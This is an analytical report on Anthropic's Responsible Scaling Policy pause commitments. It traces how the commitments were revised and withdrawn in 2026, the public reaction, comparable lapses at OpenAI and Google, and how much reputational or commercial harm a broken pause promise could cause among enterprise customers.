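# What Anthropic would lose by breaking a public commitment to pause

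## What Anthropic has promised about pausing, and what is still in force

Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy contained a pause commitment, a public promise to stop or delay training or releasing AI models under stated conditions.

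Anthropic wrote the policy, interprets it and can amend it. Because the policy is voluntary, the company's main reason to keep to it may be the risk of losing business, influence or staff if others came to trust it less. Any estimate of that loss has to start from what the policy says. Anthropic has revised the wording eight times since 2023, and it no longer includes the original promise to pause.

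### The original promise, 2023 to 2025

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it described the first version as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

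The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. This commitment created a duty to pause, because training or release had to wait if the safeguards weren't ready. The duty depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, so it applied regardless of what OpenAI or Google did.

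The promise was never irrevocable, though. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. The policy's text had also always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not adhering to similar ones. The same writer conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Both points bear on Anthropic's reputation, because a careful reader could have seen that the promise could be changed, but customers and job candidates may have acted on the impression that it was binding.

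The revisions of 2024 and 2025 kept the core promise but loosened the rules around it. Version 2.0 (October 2024) gave Anthropic more freedom in how it tested models and in what counted as an adequate safeguard. Version 2.1 (March 2025) dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 (May 2025) removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, the same month Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

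### What Anthropic took out in February 2026

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans are measures Anthropic intends to take whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections and keeping central logs of its internal AI development. They include no duty to stop. The industry recommendations include the old standard that a developer should be able to argue strongly that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic aspires to meet these recommendations but no longer promises to do so alone.

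Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change in its introduction. It describes a collective action problem, in which no developer can make AI safe by acting alone because the total risk depends on all of them. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the outcome. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

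Anthropic gave further, more practical reasons in its February announcement. The capability thresholds had proved blurry. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not establish that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. The US federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the higher safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged RAND's own top standard for protecting a model "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written the ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements to be easy to meet, but it said it had rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

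The collective-action argument is decent, but it doesn't justify everything Anthropic withdrew. It is a reason not to pause when careless rivals are close behind. It has little force when Anthropic is far ahead or its rivals are just as careful, the two cases in which Anthropic kept a duty to delay. The practical reasons concern how hard the promise had become to keep. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its web page about the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently. So Anthropic withdrew the promise when it was becoming more likely to restrict what the company could do. Some readers took the change badly, including the blogger thezvi, who wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises people had relied on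 in important decisions.

### Appendix A: when Anthropic must still delay

The remaining pause commitments are in Appendix A of version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic calls them competitor-contingent commitments because each depends on what other companies are doing. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, so the exact wording may have changed again. Any later version would be on Anthropic's web page for the policy.

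The two commitments that can force a delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years' progress happens in one, and automation of research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean growth of about 81-fold, because each year's gains multiply the last.

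| Scenario | Trigger | Duty | Who judges the trigger | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic, both on its own model and on its rivals' progress | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
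| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Anthropic, on its best reading of its rivals' safety work | Yes, as needed, until it matches them |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Anthropic, on both the benefit and the cost | Not necessarily |

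Anthropic itself judges whether the scenario in each row has arrived, and Appendix A gives no outside body a say. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff, makes the judgment calls on how to read the policy. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario has arrived. It must delay only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, so it has no duty to delay when that evidence is thin.

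The duty that comes with being in the lead ends when a rival catches up, even if the model is still just as dangerous. The duty may also rarely take effect, because it requires clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Appendix A does not define "soon", but on almost any reading, a gap of a few months makes such evidence hard to obtain.

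The commitment about competitors with strong safety measures has a different weakness. It applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If three cautious companies and one reckless one all have highly capable models, Anthropic has no lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so neither duty to delay applies. Anthropic argues that pausing alone does harm in this situation, so the gap is deliberate. This situation also looks like one of the more likely outcomes.

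General upleveling never requires Anthropic to halt training. If a rival found a cheap and clearly better way to stop thieves from copying a model, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match it but could keep training in the meantime.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had said, some weeks before November 30, that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If that is the threshold in the policy, as it appears to be, Anthropic already has a highly capable model, and its duty to delay depends entirely on what it believes about its competitors.

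For cases outside the table, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It clarified the point in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers questioned the wording of version 3.0. On its policy page, Anthropic said it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. These statements express an intention and reserve a freedom, so Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking a promise.

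An approval rule partly closes the gap created by the reckless company. Anthropic may want to go ahead because rivals' models already pose similar risks, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must explicitly approve the Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic assessment of its models' risks, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The LTBT is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects a majority of the company's board. Anthropic must also describe how it compares with its competitors, how far the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation.

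On paper, this gives the trustees a veto in the case where Appendix A requires no delay. But Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so the trustees may vote on a report after the model is already in use. The veto also applies only if someone inside Anthropic first decides that the argument played a "major" role.

### The delay of November 30, 2026

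On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Reporters disagreed about whether the delay affected the model's release or its training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the release. Constantin wrote that training was delayed, as did Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, referred to training in the text despite the headline.

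*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the relevant paragraph of Amodei's essay. In it, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights, which are the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, which is how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei added that the decision was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

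The reports of a halted release referred to real but separate events. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. He wrote that it had also held one frontier model back from full internal use while it strengthened its monitoring. He did not mention six weeks in connection with either measure.

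Anthropic may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Because the test is Anthropic's own satisfaction, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has been met.

Amodei also announced a trial waiting period. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The restriction does not cover safety research or ordinary commercial use. Amodei suggested a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for a future law. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) objected that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait unless competitors had to do the same. Häggström calculated that 14-day waits for six more generations of models would add up to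 84 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much these measures slow AI progress, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. Other research at Anthropic continues during the six-week pretraining delay, and Lifland's median estimate is that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait does more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are rough outputs from one group's model, but they suggest that halting one activity for six weeks slows progress much less than halting all development for six weeks.

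It is also unclear whether the delay interrupted anything. Archimedes, a LessWrong commenter, asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. That would contradict Amodei, who says Anthropic decided to require a higher standard than it then had and moved the start date to meet it. Outsiders have little evidence besides his account.

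The November delay is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic would keep a promise to pause. In the paragraph announcing the delay, Amodei presented it as a proactive choice and did not invoke Appendix A. Anthropic has therefore shown that it will accept a delay it has chosen, at a time when investors did not react badly (Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7 percent when trading opened). November did not test the harder case, in which Anthropic had promised a delay and no longer wanted it.

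*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains one more sentence that sounds like a pause commitment. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely, but added that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". The trigger is a change of mind inside Anthropic, which nobody outside the company could observe or date.

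### Three ways out of a promise

Anthropic could openly withdraw, reinterpret, or quietly break any of these commitments, and the likely damage to its reputation depends on which it does.

Open withdrawal means announcing that a commitment no longer applies, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the LTBT, and Anthropic publishes the new text, with a note of what changed, on or before the day it takes effect. The LTBT does not have to consent, and Anthropic does not have to give advance notice. Anthropic could therefore delete Appendix A on the morning it was about to constrain the company and still comply with its own policy. The deletion would be public, however, and critics could say exactly when it happened.

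Reinterpretation means that Anthropic keeps the wording of a commitment but decides that it does not cover the case at hand. Appendix A leaves a lot of room for this, since the company could conclude, perhaps honestly, that a rival will "soon" have a highly capable model or that its own lead is no longer "significant". Changes to definitions can have a similar effect. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a model does not cross the research threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. That makes the threshold, and so the duty to delay, harder to trigger. Anthropic published the change and said that steady progress is not the runaway acceleration the threshold exists to catch. That reason is plausible, but a skeptic would have to follow the changelog closely to notice the change.

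A quiet breach means breaking a commitment without saying so while it is still publicly in force. Anthropic has already committed a small one. In October 2024 it disclosed that during the policy's first year it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. None of the lapses involved a pause, and the company reported them itself. A quiet breach of the present commitments would be more serious. Examples would be restarting pretraining in December while the public believed Anthropic was waiting for January, or putting a new model to work on its successor in the first 14 days. Anthropic would lose nothing until somebody found out, and then it would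 have to answer for the concealment as well as the broken promise.

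## What followed when the pause commitment was dropped in February 2026

Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, so people who had believed the promise could react. Their reactions over the following weeks are the closest thing to a test of what the company would lose by breaking a pause commitment. The test was poor in several ways, but it showed who objected and why.

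### The announcement and the headlines

Anthropic presented the new policy as an improvement. Its announcement credited the old version with pushing staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first one. Anthropic also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding and says it will openly grade itself on. The word "pause" does not appear in the announcement. Anthropic wrote that some measures were now recommendations for the whole industry, and readers had to infer from this that it had dropped the promise.

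*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, as calling the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change. TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

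TIME also interviewed Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Painter thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the plan for regular risk reporting, but worried that without a fixed threshold, the danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

Most of the press described a retreat. Duffy and Eadicicco wrote for CNN that the company was loosening its core safety principle in response to competition. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was dialing back its AI safety commitments. Semafor was more sympathetic, noting that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*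 linked the change to a dispute with the US defense department that came to a head the same day, and described the old tripwires as a big part of Anthropic's pitch to businesses and consumers.

An Anthropic spokesperson told CNN that the new policy was the company's strongest yet on public accountability and transparency, and that Anthropic had said from the beginning that it would need to revise the policy quickly. Critics accepted that the policy could change but did not think this resolved their concerns.

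### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic had always reserved the power to amend the policy, and its board approved version 3.0, though only "very recently" before publication, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky also relied on the policy's warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals did not match them. He wrote that the policy had always contained this warning, but version 1.0 did not. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. It described only one situation that might justify a substantial loosening, an "extreme emergency" far more serious than commercial rivalry with OpenAI and Google. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would act only in consultation with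 governments.

In a footnote to version 1.0, in 2023, Anthropic also rejected an argument that it now makes. It said it would ignore the effects of other companies' language models when judging how dangerous its own were, to avoid a race to the bottom. If other models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In February 2026 Kaplan defended the new policy partly by describing a scenario in which rivals were going ahead and Anthropic was adding no further risk. Anthropic had also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, which suggests it wanted readers to take the possibility seriously.

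Anthropic added the broader exit in version 2.0, in October 2024. As worded in version 2.2, it applied if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic amended the whole policy instead of using this exit, explaining that it wanted to make the change before its models reached the higher safety levels.

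Williams and Freund read the footnote as making all the old commitments conditional in principle, but Anthropic has described them differently. The introduction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the old policy bound the company to reduce its own risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government about the 2023 policy, Anthropic said it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

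So the text supports the critics for the first year and is more mixed after that. In 2023, a careful reader had good reason to think that Anthropic would pause whatever its competitors did. From October 2024, such a reader could find a way out of that commitment, but only in a footnote.

### What employees told people

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to one so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. According to Habryka, employees also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders cannot check them.

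In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment and dismissed such complaints as "exceedingly lazy takes". After the withdrawal, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, and had not claimed that they would never move. That is a fair reading of the question he was answering, but anyone who saw him rebuke the critic would probably have concluded that Anthropic was bound. Hubinger had also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was near zero.

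Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the company now takes. He said this reflected poor judgment and deserved criticism, and included himself among those who had acted poorly. He thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, but he did not dispute the general pattern.

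Thomas also disclosed that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to Anthropic staff by January 2025. Anthropic published version 2.2 four months later with the original commitment still in its opening summary. For about a year, then, employees could see that Anthropic might drop the promise, while the public could not. Anthropic did not act against the promise in that time, so this was not a quiet breach, but it weakens the claim that the company told people as soon as it could.

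There is less evidence that outsiders relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to brush off critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to impose strict ones. Thomas conceded that the policy had played some role in recruiting, but he thought an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. On regulation, he replied that the voluntary commitments were meant to make similar legal requirements more likely. These general statements don't establish how many people took a job or dropped a campaign because they expected Anthropic to pause.

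### Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise

Much of Anthropic's public defense addressed whether pausing alone would make the world safer, but the company's best-known critics mostly did not dispute the decision. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that abandoning it was right, given what Anthropic is trying to do. He still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. thezvi similarly wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it had promised to, but he thought that having a good reason to break a promise does not cancel the consequences of breaking it.

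Anthropic's collective-action argument therefore addresses a complaint that few people were making. It also doesn't explain why the company failed to foresee the problem, since competition among AI developers was well known in 2023. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the most direct answer when he said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026. His answer explains the change, but it is also an admission that Anthropic based an unconditional promise on a forecast of other people's behavior.

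thezvi thanked Anthropic for giving notice and thought it far better to withdraw the commitment openly than to violate it silently later. But he also thought the episode would make future coordination harder, both among AI companies and between them and governments.

Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word. It encouraged people to treat the pause commitment as binding, then dropped it for a reason it had rejected in its own 2023 text. But it did so through a procedure it had always reserved, and before it had a model that would have required a pause. That distinguishes it from a company that releases a dangerous model after promising not to.

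### Why two outside researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund, writing on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance institute, at first reacted badly to version 3.0. They worried mainly that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Because of the old commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn heavy scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They did not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admitted an unacceptable risk and justified going ahead anyway. They also thought other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

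They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They thought Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exit in the footnote, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they preferred. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the Roadmap, which gives outsiders specific goals to check. Their approval was conditional because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

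Another reason they gave for being less concerned than others was that they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. A company can only lose trust that people have placed in it, and these two had placed little in this promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, made the same point more harshly, writing that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. The loss fell mainly on people who had defended Anthropic to skeptics like him.

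Those people now discount whatever the company promises next. thezvi wrote that from this point there were no commitments, "only statements of intent". When Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to future reporting under the new policy, Habryka objected to the word. This damage to Anthropic's reputation makes the promises that remain in Appendix A less credible. thezvi said he would change his mind if Anthropic paused for an extended period and lost something important by doing so. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November probably falls short of that.

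Disappointed supporters had few better alternatives. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* treated the withdrawal as part of a race to the bottom and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no robust commitment against releasing highly dangerous models either. A customer or job candidate who cared about such commitments could think less of Anthropic and still prefer it to its rivals.

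### Broken promises at OpenAI and Google

Two cases at other companies come closer to a quiet breach. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and set up a "superalignment" team to lead the work. Outsiders could not see how much computing power the team received. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that its allocation had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

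The pledge was loosely worded, and because it covered four years, OpenAI could have argued that it still had time to deliver. OpenAI got bad press, and Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks. But ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 200 million in August 2024, and in October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion. The company might have grown faster without the scandal, but any difference was too small to see from outside.

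Google's lapse was easier to spot. Google and other AI developers had promised governments that they would publish safety information about their most capable models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and published a short card about three weeks later, which several outside experts criticized as thin. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, which the company denied. Google was not fined, and its Gemini app kept gaining users that summer.

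Anyone could see that Google's document was missing, while the truth about OpenAI's computing pledge came out only after people left and talked. Neither company visibly lost customers. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect, and Anthropic might have more to lose, because neither promise was a promise to stop and neither company had built its public identity around safety to the same degree. Still, these cases give little support to the idea that customers punish AI companies for breaking safety promises.

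### The limits of February 2026 as a test

The same week gave people a strong reason to think better of Anthropic. On the day the new policy appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday to lift its restrictions on military use of Claude. Two days later, Amodei declared that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards as dispute nears*). A source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the policy change was unrelated to the dispute, but even if that is right, the public saw both at once. thezvi criticized the broken promise but credited Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs against the government. The dispute also threatened part of Anthropic's business, so it could have hidden a loss from dropping the pause commitment or caused unrelated losses.

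Rapid growth makes any effect even harder to find. In March the Center for AI Safety said that more than a million people a day were joining Anthropic's service. At that rate, the loss of a few thousand users over a policy document would not have been noticeable. A boycott by a large share of customers would have been visible, so the episode counts against the most dramatic predictions.

Anthropic also withdrew the promise before it had to give anything up to keep it. It was not pausing at the time, and critics were arguing about what it might do later, not accusing it of having just released a model that the old policy would have blocked. People would probably react more strongly to a dangerous model already in use, especially if it had hurt someone.

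Most importantly, Anthropic announced what it was doing, and much of the leniency it received depended on that. Williams and Freund came to accept the change partly because they preferred honesty to a promise nobody would keep, and partly because they expected to learn more from the new reports. A concealed breach would remove the first reason and make the reports hard to believe. We can therefore infer little from February 2026 about how much a concealed breach would harm Anthropic, except that it would probably do more harm than the open withdrawal did.

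## Enterprise customers: how much business depends on trust

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and many can stop buying at short notice. If breaking a pause commitment quickly cost the company a lot of money, the loss would probably come from these customers. The best guide to its size is how customers have reacted to other shocks, especially the US government's attempt to blacklist the company.

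### Who buys from Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. About $13.1 billion of that, or roughly 80 percent, came from business customers who pay by usage.

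Customers who pay by use can cut their spending without cancelling. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion over the following three months. At that pace, the contracted business covered less than two months of sales.

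Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did. In 2025 two customers, unnamed in the S-1, each supplied 12 percent of revenue. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that from January to September 2026 no customer supplied more than 10 percent, and the top five together supplied about 25 percent. Those five still averaged well over $1.5 billion each in nine months. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, counted more than 1,000 customers in June with contracts worth over $1 million a year. Anthropic could lose a few dozen of those without outsiders noticing, but the loss of a top-five customer would probably make the news.

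Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, which sell Claude alongside their own services. McEachran puts the share at 47 percent in 2025, all through Amazon and Google, and 48 percent in the first nine months of 2026. It was 11 percent in 2023, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language article that draws on Reuters' reporting. The article also says Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they brought in.

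These two companies could punish Anthropic far more severely than any ordinary customer could. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms, which might affect how hard they promote its models. But they also own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing power to it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than from its advertising business. A shareholder with that much to lose is unlikely to drop Claude over a broken safety promise unless its own customers insist.

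### What a buyer means by trust

Breaking a commitment to pause would directly damage only one of the kinds of trust that matter to business customers, and probably the one most of them care about least.

Data protection is a high priority for banks, hospitals and law firms, which don't want a supplier to keep copies of what their staff type into Claude. Many customers want zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic stores nothing. This led to conflict in 2026, because Anthropic argues that it can't easily detect some misuse, such as criminals using a customer's stolen login, unless it can monitor traffic. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a proposed solution, a system the company had worked on with more than 100 customers that keeps the data needed for misuse checks in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the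 system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on the Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models.

These customers obtained an arrangement that lets them rely less on Anthropic's word. If the company later broke a pause commitment, a bank that held its own data would have little new reason to worry about that data. Losing trust in one promise is less likely to make a customer doubt another when the customer has a technical safeguard for the second.

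Reliability is a more ordinary concern. Buyers want Claude to be available, give consistent results and cost roughly what they expected. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* names costs and trust as measures that matter to businesses, and says recent usage limits had frustrated many of Anthropic's customers. Breaking a promise to pause wouldn't make the service less reliable, and it might even make more computing power available for a new model that customers wanted.

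Predictable behavior is more closely connected to pausing. A company that lets Claude change its software or handle its accounts needs to know that Claude will stay within its instructions. Anthropic delayed its next model in November partly to improve alignment, and that work can make a model both safer for the world and better behaved in a customer's systems. If Anthropic broke a commitment by skipping such work, customers might get a worse product. But they would react to the mistakes they saw, and many would never learn that a broken promise had caused them.

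A pause commitment promises restraint about catastrophic risk, which benefits customers no more than anyone else. If Anthropic holds back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a bank that uses Claude is no safer than a bank that uses a rival's model. Economists would call this restraint a public good, and buyers rarely pay much extra for something they can enjoy without paying. Some customers will care anyway, because their directors or staff have strong views or because they have told their own clients that they choose suppliers responsibly. These customers probably don't account for most of the revenue.

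The strongest argument for a larger loss is that a quiet breach would also be a lie, or close to one. Customers can't inspect how Anthropic trains its models or handles every security problem, so they have to take some of its assurances on faith. Even a customer who didn't care about pauses might wonder what else the company was hiding. Such doubts are probably the main commercial danger of a quiet breach.

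### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's status as a public benefit corporation as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". In the same filing, Anthropic tells investors that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are there to help balance the company's goals.

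The rest of the S-1 is more restrained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was among the sharpest critics of the February change. If Anthropic had expected customers to pay a large premium for its willingness to stop, it would have had good reason to tell investors so, but on Mowshowitz's reading it did closer to the opposite.

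The S-1 treats reputation as a commercial risk. It warns that the dispute with the defense department could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Customers might delay buying, decide not to buy, or ask for extra protections in their contracts. They could react in the same ways to a broken pause commitment, though only a decision not to buy would clearly mean a lost customer.

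### Why businesses choose a model

Evidence about buyers' reasons is weaker than the sales figures. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability, security and business value as the main challenges in getting businesses to adopt AI. That list and Forrester's are the judgments of analysts who advise technology buyers. They may well be right, but neither includes an estimate of what share of buyers would leave over a given problem. No public survey appears to have asked Claude's business customers whether they would leave if Anthropic broke a promise to pause.

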